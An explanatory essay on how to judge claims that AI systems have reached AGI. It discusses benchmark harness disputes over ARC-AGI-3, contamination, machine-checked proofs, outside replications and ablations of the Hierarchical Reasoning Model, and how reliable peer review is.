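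Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those figures come from the maximum-effort run with the provider's harness, which scored 98.6%, not from the 99.9% run. But Astra cost much more than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

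OpenAI had objected to the standard conditions before Astra's release. In July 2026 its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

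There is a good case for OpenAI's settings. People remember why they made their last move, so a test that makes the model forget its reasons hardly compares the two on equal terms. OpenAI also uses these settings in its own products, and they contain no advice about the games.

The foundation adopted its policy because it wanted to compare all companies' models under the same conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence. The foundation had also seen that results obtained with a harness can mislead. A harness built at Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. If people design a harness after studying some of the games, the score partly reflects their own intelligence.

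That objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, because memory is useful for almost any task. The provider's harness is the fairer test of a claim about the product people use, while the standard harness is better for comparing companies. The 37-point gap also suggests a real weakness in Astra, which often failed to write down what it would need later. The foundation now publishes both scores.

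### Why the foundation didn't call Astra AGI

The foundation called Astra's efficiency "a material milestone" but did not claim that the model was AGI. When it launched the games, it had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

The foundation presented its human results as proof that AGI did not yet exist, but it can say without moving the goalposts that a system that learns these games might still not be AGI. If an AGI must be able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, then failing to learn these games shows that a system isn't one, but learning them is only one of many possible tests. Passing should still make us more confident, though not certain, that the system is AGI.

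ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation admitted that it had also been wrong to expect AI to need many more moves than people even after learning to solve the games. The finding removes a good piece of evidence for the argument that language models can't be AGI because they learn inefficiently from new experience.

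Other companies soon caught up. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the provider's. The games are no longer much use for comparing the best models.

### Contamination

A high score means less if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Keeping the questions secret doesn't always prevent it. A company can have a model write thousands of puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, and then train on the successful solutions. With enough of this training, even a secret puzzle will resemble ones in the training data.

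The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt didn't give them or mention ARC.

More recent results are also consistent with contamination. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap could also come from the difference in tasks, since the older puzzles show worked examples and the newer games require exploration.

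Test designers guard against memorisation by keeping part of a test private. The ARC Prize Foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately different from the public ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, also has a private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public ones.

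Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, suggests the stricter method of training a system only on material from before a certain date, then asking it to make a discovery that people made later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier ideas and needed no experiments. Success would be convincing, but somebody would have to train a powerful model just for the test.

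The foundation did not report anything in Astra's play that resembled the colour codes. Astra gradually recorded the rules of each game in its notes, as someone learning the game would. But the games had to pass through OpenAI's computers during the test, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games.

In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a different complaint from independent researchers, who said Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation, which means trying many versions of the instructions and keeping the one that works best. This complaint is reasonable for tests that OpenAI ran itself, but less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation ran that test and its policy is to give every model the same short instructions.

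### From scores to general ability

Even without contamination, a score is evidence only about what the test measures. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and leaves out much of human intelligence. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said a high score alone can't establish that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence.

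Both objections concern construct validity. One way to check it is to see whether a good score predicts the other results it should. If ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability to learn, a model that does well on it should also do well on very different tests.

The AGI Society, an organisation for AGI researchers, compared Astra with tests that people have proposed for general intelligence. These include the Turing test; Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do people's jobs; and ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed abilities, and for the Turing test the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores on the benchmarks that OpenAI reported ranged from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of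 extremely hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

Supporters of the claim could reply that Astra is good at many things, and that this is what "general" means. Psychologists make a similar argument about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a common factor, *g*, for general intelligence.

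*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. For the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, this average accounted for 90% of the variation. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%.

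This is weaker evidence for a single general ability than it seems, because a statistical factor isn't necessarily a cause. Among children of different ages, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed rise together because all three increase with age. Newer language models likewise tend to be better at everything than older ones. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the figure fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the pattern. Models also learn from much of the same text, which could make their scores rise together without any common ability.

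Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have built models that specialise in reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second group contained four models, which is too few to establish a decline.

The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If none of the models could form lasting memories, and none of the benchmarks tested memory, scores on the different benchmarks could still be perfectly correlated. A strong general factor would therefore show that the tested abilities go together, but it wouldn't show that the benchmarks cover every ability general intelligence requires.

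### The Navier–Stokes proof

Companies also support their claims with demonstrations, which are single achievements chosen because they are impressive. On 8 September 2026, within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, which is a point where the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer.

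OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is correct. The company published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that it establishes statements C and D in the official problem description, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats the problem as resolved. But the proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. Scientific American reports that the problem as written is solved, but that many experts think of it as a problem without such a force, and it is unclear whether the method can be extended to that case. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

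The proof is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because a different, unreleased model found it. OpenAI described that model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Astra translated the argument into Lean and verified it in 17 hours, which is impressive but requires different abilities from finding a proof. The AGI Society notes that abilities shown by several systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. This also applies to using earlier GPT models as evidence about Astra, but less strongly, because a new model usually keeps most of its predecessor's abilities.

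Demonstrations can also mislead when a company shows its successes and hides its failures. OpenAI was fairly open about this. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes its statement that it tried the model on every open Millennium Prize problem (there were six) and a few others. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked at once, for about 88 hours, and that the Navier–Stokes work alone cost millions of dollars.

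If a system has a 10% chance of solving each of these six problems, it has a 47% chance of solving at least one when it tries them all. One success in six attempts is compatible with a fairly low success rate. The number of attempts matters to anyone estimating how often the system would succeed on other problems, but it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

Contamination is possible here too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of this work before the pair released it. But the company can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster says he is making no accusation. If the drafts did help, the proof is still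 valid but is weaker evidence that an AI can come up with such ideas by itself.

### Ceiling and floor

A famous proof by an AI system shows the best the system can do, but anyone who wants to rely on it also needs to know what it can do every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

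GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of the questions correctly on a single try, but met the stricter standard of 16 correct answers for only 83.4% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, scored 97.8% and 92.4%. If GPT-6 Astra's errors had been random, it would have met the stricter standard only about 59% of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated in certain questions, some of which it got wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

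These results don't show that Astra is less reliable than a person, because nobody tested people by the strict standard. People had one attempt at each question and no calculator, and they answered 90.8% of their questions correctly, which is below Astra's score. At that rate, they would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time if their errors were independent. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models probably make fewer errors in everyday use.

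More importantly, people and models struggle with different things. Among the 19 types of question with enough data, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. People had most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures, which people found easy, was among the models' weakest areas. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, which may exaggerate the contrast.

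We can safely assume that a person who can do research mathematics can also count mugs. Exams for people rely on assumptions like this, but it is a mistake to apply them to AI. Walsh told Information Age he was sure that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. The study nearly confirms this, although it didn't test any children.

### Paid work

The natural way to test a claim under the work-based definition in OpenAI's Charter is to give the system real jobs. Hawkins argues for this approach in general, because tests based on our intuitions about intelligence have a poor record. He also grades tasks by how much the system must decide for itself. The user describes the problem and what the solution should include at the lowest level, but names only a general area at the highest, where the system has to find problems worth solving.

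The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as that of the professional a client paid to do them. The best agent at that time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

Astra outplayed the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3 but matched professionals on about one freelance project in five. The freelance figure comes from a competitor, which had an interest in publishing a comparison that its own model won. But even if the true figure were twice as high, Astra would fall short of the Charter's standard of outperforming people at *most* valuable work. The index is also easier than many jobs in one way, because freelance projects come with a client's instructions, while many employees have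 to work out for themselves what needs doing.

The result doesn't refute Brockman or Huang, because neither said he was using the Charter's definition. It can also go out of date quickly. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so a sceptic who cites the index needs to give the date and the model.

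## What does an independent check add?

A developer who announces a high score usually also explains what produced it. Outsiders can check the score by replicating it, preferably on held-out questions. They need ablations to check the explanation. Someone who only wants the best puzzle-solver may not care about the explanation, but a route claim depends on it, because a good score is evidence for a new design only if the design produced the score.

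### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a version with only 27 million parameters solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first of François Chollet's tests. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger language model, had scored 34.5%. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule connecting the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues also made a route claim, calling HRM a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation".

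The model keeps two lists of numbers, *L* and *H*, and updates them with two small networks, *f* and *g*:

*L ← f(L, H, x)*

*H ← g(H, L)*

Here *x* is the puzzle. The fast network *f* runs several times, then the slow network *g* runs once. After a few of these rounds, the model converts *H* into an answer. An outer loop then repeats the process from the current *L* and *H*, up to 16 times, to improve the answer. During training, the model gets a correction after every pass. The two speeds imitate the brain. According to Wang and colleagues, its slow regions plan and guide faster ones that handle details.

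The HRM researchers' evidence couldn't show that this hierarchy was responsible for the score. They reported that HRM did more than twice as well as an ordinary transformer, the standard type of network behind language models. But they had added two things at once, the hierarchy and a procedure that decides how many passes to make through the outer loop. They also found that after training, activity in *H* varied in about three times as many independent ways as activity in *L*, which is fairly close to the ratio other researchers had measured in mouse brains. They admitted that this evidence was only correlational.

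### What ARC Prize found

The paper spread quickly, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, tested the model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which it published that August, reports a score of 32% on 100 puzzles that aren't available online. The run cost $148.50.

The model, HRM, scored 32% on the hidden puzzles, nine points below the 41% that ARC Prize gives as the original claim. Luck alone could explain the gap, since it could move a score of this size by about nine points in either direction on only 100 puzzles. The hidden puzzles may also have been harder, because nobody had made sure that they matched the public ones in difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected a score of 10% or less if the model had merely been fitted to the public set, so the result roughly supports the original claim. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, or two or three of 120 puzzles,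 which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

Sapient had released its code, so ARC Prize could also run ablations. It first replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM, and the two scored the same with a single pass through the outer loop. Even the five points may overstate what the two-speed design contributed, because nobody had tuned the transformer for the task and HRM used more computation.

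The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one refinement of the first answer raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with refinement. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* reports that a model with no refinement scored 18.6%, while one trained with up to 16 passes but limited to a single pass in the test scored 34.9%. Letting it use all 16 passes raised the score only to 39.0%.

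ARC Prize then examined what the model had learned from. Sapient had trained it on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it would be tested on. The training data left out the answers to the final test grids, so this wasn't cheating. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles and trained only on examples from the 400, the model still scored 31%. Training on the other puzzles had therefore added only about ten points.

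Sapient also made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping its colours. Using 300 copies worked almost as well, and with 30 the score fell by only about four points.

The code also revealed that HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without further training, which wasn't apparent from the score. When HRM answers a puzzle, it sees the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, but not the worked examples, so it must already have learned in training which rule goes with that label. IBM adds that the results for Sudoku, mazes and ARC came from three separate models, each trained for one kind of problem. These limitations leave HRM far from general-purpose reasoning, regardless of its score.

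ARC Prize was not neutral, because Konstantin Schürholt, who led the analysis, works at Ndea, a laboratory that Chollet co-founded to pursue a different route to AGI. But ARC Prize published its code, and other researchers soon tested the same explanation.

### Further checks and the authors' response

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow network and doubled the size of the fast one. The simpler model did as well or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared five designs on difficult Sudoku puzzles. Those that repeatedly refined their answers improved with each pass, while the others hardly improved. A transformer with refinement but no hierarchy solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

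Rodrigues and Kang also altered *L* and *H* while the model was working. They found that the developing solution was mostly in *H* for Sudoku but mostly in *L* for mazes, although *H* still mattered for the final answer in mazes. If *H* did the planning and *L* assisted it, one would expect the same division of labour in both tasks. Drew McDermott's advice about suggestive names applies here, since calling *H* the "high-level module" had made it easy to assume that it planned.

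Sapient's researchers helped ARC Prize with its analysis. They said they had tried giving the model the worked examples directly, which did well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but using labels did much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize didn't test this. Fortune reported in November 2025 that HRM's creators still believed the design could surpass transformers entirely.

Their most substantial response so far is a new experiment, reported in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a modified HRM with a billion parameters on language and compared it with other designs that used about the same amount of computation. HRM scored 84.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, while an ordinary transformer with three times as many parameters scored 75.7%. On a reading test, HRM scored 82.2%, compared with 76.2% for a transformer that repeated its layers but had no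 hierarchy.

That comparison is fairer than the one in the 2025 paper because it includes a looped model without the hierarchy. It suggests that using two speeds may help with language even if it did little for ARC puzzles. But the comparison comes from people with a stake in the design, and the new model also contains other changes. Outsiders would need to repeat the ablations before crediting the hierarchy. The result also doesn't support the original explanation, which was about a different task.

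### The Tiny Recursive Model

The check also helped another researcher build a better model. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cited ARC Prize's finding that most of the gain came from repeated correction, and set out to make better use of the steps inside each pass. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won the first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition.

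The new model uses one network for both jobs, and its design isn't justified by comparison to the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau reinterpreted *H* as the model's current answer and *L* as its working notes. Keeping both is useful because the notes record how the model reached its answer, and without a separate *H* the model would have to store the answer among them.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also dropped a mathematical shortcut. Sapient had saved memory by adjusting the network based only on its last two steps. A theorem justifies this if the repeated steps have reached a fixed point, where another step would change nothing. HRM took only a few steps, with no guarantee that it had reached one. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 56.5% with the shortcut and 87.4% when its training covered a full round of steps. HRM can also fail on a Sudoku with only one empty cell, which *Are Your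 Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) attributes to the same false assumption that the steps reach a fixed point.

Accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the answer and the notes into one list, which seemed to support the hierarchy. But Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, built a version with one list that beat the Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the numbers in their list change quickly and others slowly, and the model takes its answer only from the slow ones.

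So Sapient may have been right that different speeds are useful but wrong that they require a planner and a worker. The episode also shows why a single ablation can mislead. If a system gets worse when someone removes a part, the part may be essential, or the person may not have found a good way to do without it.

### Two claims that outsiders couldn't confirm

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He had adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by training it to notice and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. He released the parameters, so other people could test the model within days. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that it did worse than the original Llama model.

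Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload. Testers then used a private version on a server and got better results, but these still did not match the ones he had reported, and the testers could not examine the model producing the answers. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data, published the data and the testing code. He acknowledged that a bug had inflated the scores on two mathematics tests.

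A failure to reproduce a result removes most of the reason to believe it until somebody finds the fault and repeats the test. It doesn't prove dishonesty, or even that the result was wrong, since a damaged file can lower a score. The private server was a poor substitute for a working download because people using it had to trust the claimant again.

Integral AI's claim has been much harder to check. On 8 December 2025, the company, founded by two former Google employees, announced the "world's first AGI-capable model". It set three criteria for AGI: a system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas without existing data or human help, do so safely and reliably, and use no more energy than a person would to learn the same skill. The company said that robots had learned new skills without supervision, but its announcement doesn't name a skill or give any scores, and it published no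 code or technical paper with the announcement.

RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* reports a claim by the company's chief executive, Jad Tarifi, that the model learned the warehouse puzzle game Sokoban from scratch. It also reports that the company demonstrated planning software for Honda's research division, and that the model met the three criteria in a closed test environment, a result the wider scientific community had not verified at the time. In *Did Integral AI’s Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) found the claim credible after interviewing Tarifi, but a long interview mostly shows how well someone can explain an idea.

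The term "AGI-capable" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model already is AGI or that it might become AGI later. Integral AI calls the model "still in its infancy", which suggests that the company is presenting a claim to have a route to AGI as a claim to have reached it.

Yet the energy criterion would be quite easy to test. A person's body uses roughly 100 watts, so 20 hours of practice takes about 2 kilowatt-hours. A single high-end AI chip drawing 700 watts would use that much in just under three hours. Integral AI would only have to name a skill, publish the electricity readings and say whether it counts the energy used in earlier training. Until it does something like this, its claim is neither confirmed nor refuted, and people have much less evidence for judging it than they had with HRM or even Reflection 70B.

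### The Riemann hypothesis

Some results require no trust in the person who announces them. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers *s* is the sum

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …*

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that wherever else it equals zero, the real part of *s* is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

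The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the language OpenAI also used for its Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody could carefully read that much, but nobody has to, because a small program called the kernel checks every step. It accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it, or why.

People still have to check that the theorem in the file really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions beyond the usual axioms of mathematics, because the kernel can't. Someone could, for example, define the zeta function wrongly and prove something trivial. These checks are manageable because the statement takes only a few lines in Lean's standard library. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had certified the proof one day after its release,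 following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true, regardless of Anthropic's reputation and commercial interests. But checking the proof can't establish how much of the work Claude did, because the proof would be just as valid if Alpöge had written every line alone. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That account is probably honest, but people have to take Alpöge's word for it, which they don't have to do for the proof.

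Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends stating both the claim that the evidence supports and the stronger claim that it doesn't for any result that comes from AI. For a machine-checked proof, the supported claim is that the proof meets the stated formal conditions. For the Riemann proof, one unsupported claim would be that Claude is generally intelligent.

The proof is still good evidence about what AI can do in mathematics. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used this problem as their example of insight that nobody can schedule, so the proof is strong evidence against the view that AI can only help with routine work. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. In *ARC Prize 2025*, published ten months before the proof, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably automate tasks when its training data covered the subject well and something could automatically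 verify the answers. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions, but running a school or advising a friend does not, because no automatic check rejects a bad decision as soon as someone makes it.

### A scale of checks

The checks below run from those that require the most trust in the claimant to those that require the least.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
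| Private demonstration | The system did something under conditions its developer chose | Whether it would work again or elsewhere | Integral AI's robots |
| Developer's own score on public questions | A definite claim that others could test | Mistakes, selective reporting and contamination | HRM's original score |
| Open code or parameters | Anyone can run and inspect the system | Whether anyone has, and what they found | Reflection 70B's release |
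| Held-out test run by outsiders | The system can answer questions its developer hasn't seen | Why it succeeds, and what it can do outside the test | HRM's 32% |
| Independent replication | Other people can get the result from the published method | Whether the explanation is right | Repeating HRM's training with Sapient's code |
| Ablation by outsiders | How much a part contributes to the result | Whether it matters as much on other tasks | HRM without its hierarchy |
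| Formal proof | A precise statement follows from the axioms | Everything the statement doesn't mention | The Riemann hypothesis |

These steps can overlap. ARC Prize's test of HRM was both a held-out test and a partial replication, because the run included retraining the model. Developers can also take the steps in a different order, for example by submitting a secret model to a held-out test. The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse because both produce a percentage on what looks like the same test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the two kinds of score together and warns that it can't vouch for scores that developers report on public puzzles.

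A higher-ranked check doesn't necessarily support a broader claim. Formal proof gives the most certainty, but only for statements that can be written mathematically, and nobody has a formal definition of AGI that a computer could check a system against. Ablation is therefore the highest-ranked check available for most claims about AGI.

When a company keeps its model secret, outsiders can confirm that the model performs well, but they have to take the company's word for why. OpenAI could let ARC Prize test GPT-6 Astra on hidden games without revealing how the model works. But finding out which parts of Astra's training produced its score would require retraining it with those parts removed, and only OpenAI can do that.

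## How much does peer review tell us?

Retraining a model with one part removed takes money, code and weeks of work, so most papers about AI never get that check. They usually get peer review instead, which many company announcements don't get.

### What a reviewer does

At a large machine-learning conference, three or four unpaid reviewers usually read each paper without knowing who wrote it. They write comments and give a score, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form reviewers used at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest such conferences. The form covers originality, quality, clarity and significance. Reviewers also rate their confidence from one to five, and they can recommend acceptance even at the three lowest levels,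 whose descriptions include "Math/other details were not carefully checked."

Many reviews don't discuss the mathematics. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, examined reviews of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading conference, and found that about 43% of the human-written reviews discussed a specific equation or formal result. Some of the papers presumably had little mathematics. Reviewers also generally don't have to read appendices, where authors often put proofs and experimental details.

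Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and they have no practical way to search a company's training data for the test questions. They mostly judge whether the evidence would support the conclusion if the authors have reported it correctly. A careful reviewer of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model could have noticed that nobody had tested the outer loop without the hierarchy. But the reviewer couldn't have known the test's result, which is what changed people's minds about the model.

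### Where the paper appears

Journals can send a paper back for new experiments several times, which may take months. Their criteria also differ. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) mainly requires that the evidence support the claims and that some readers would be interested, while *Nature* also requires the result to be important. Conferences decide by a fixed date and usually allow one round of replies. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, or about 25%.

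Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, partly for discussing unfinished work. They often accept more than half of submissions. A company that says its paper was "accepted at ICLR" may mean a workshop there, which is a much weaker claim than acceptance to the main conference.

AGI researchers also have their own venues, including an annual conference that began in 2008 and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Reviewers there are more likely to understand a design like OpenCog Hyperon, but also to share its assumptions. Acceptance shows that people in this small field take the work seriously, but it is weaker evidence that a sceptic would find it convincing.

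Preprint servers don't peer-review papers. Moderators at arXiv, the main one for AI, check that a submission looks like a scholarly paper on the right subject, not that it is correct. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped taking survey and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. An essay that proposes a route to AGI without any experiments could now have trouble getting posted there.

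### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS secretly sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (25.9%). Beygelzimer and her fellow organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%). If those committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

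In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, so a second run would have replaced about half the programme. Rejections were more stable, with one committee accepting only 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. The committees agreed least about which papers deserved special presentations. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

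One committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the other accepted and 14.9% of those the other rejected. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the other committee would accept the paper by about 3.3. A rejection multiplies those odds by about 0.6, which is a fairly small change. These likelihood ratios measure how well one committee's decision predicts the other's, not whether the paper is right.

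The experiment may overstate how inconsistent the reviewers were. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the disputed papers, 48% of the time they answered that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. Counting these cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. Some authors also admitted replying properly only to the friendlier committee. But in other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

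Some of the disagreement comes from differences of taste. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that about half of the variation in scores was subjective. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when the 2021 organisers asked them which of their joint papers was better.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found no reliable trend in the randomness of reviewing at ICLR as submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, although many researchers believe that reviewing has become more random as the conferences have grown. Huang used public data to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated second committees, which disagreed with the first on 20% to 25% of papers. The method somewhat understated disagreement when Huang tested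 it against the 2021 experiment, so the true figure may be higher.

Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. If a paper's chance of acceptance stays at 15%, it has a 48% chance of getting into at least one of four conferences. Readers see the acceptance but usually don't hear about the earlier rejections.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Agreement between committees would be of little use if both overlooked the same mistakes. Between 2022 and 2024, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested whether reviewers at a leading AI conference would notice major errors. Slides in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) describe the design. The researchers wrote a paper and made three versions of it, each with one major error in the main text, in a result presented as a key contribution. The conference's ordinary process produced 79 reviews.

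Makkuni (2025) reports in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* that 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty part, 19 thought it was sound, and one said it looked "really fishy". Makkuni attributes these 74 responses to the version with the most blatant error, but the total for all three versions was 79. The exact detection rate is therefore uncertain, though it was clearly low. Shah also warns in his slides that one paper may not represent others.

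Suppose four reviewers work independently, and anyone who notices the error gets the paper rejected. If each reviewer has a 1 in 74 chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. If the five missing reviewers all noticed it too, the chance rises to about 27%. So a flawed paper that would otherwise have been accepted still gets in 73% to 95% of the time, and acceptance raises the odds that a paper is free of such an error by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.4.

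Tests with planted errors can be unfair to reviewers. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of them later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. His advice was right, even though he missed most of the errors by the journal's count. Shah's reviewers could also have stopped looking for errors because they disliked the paper for some other reason.

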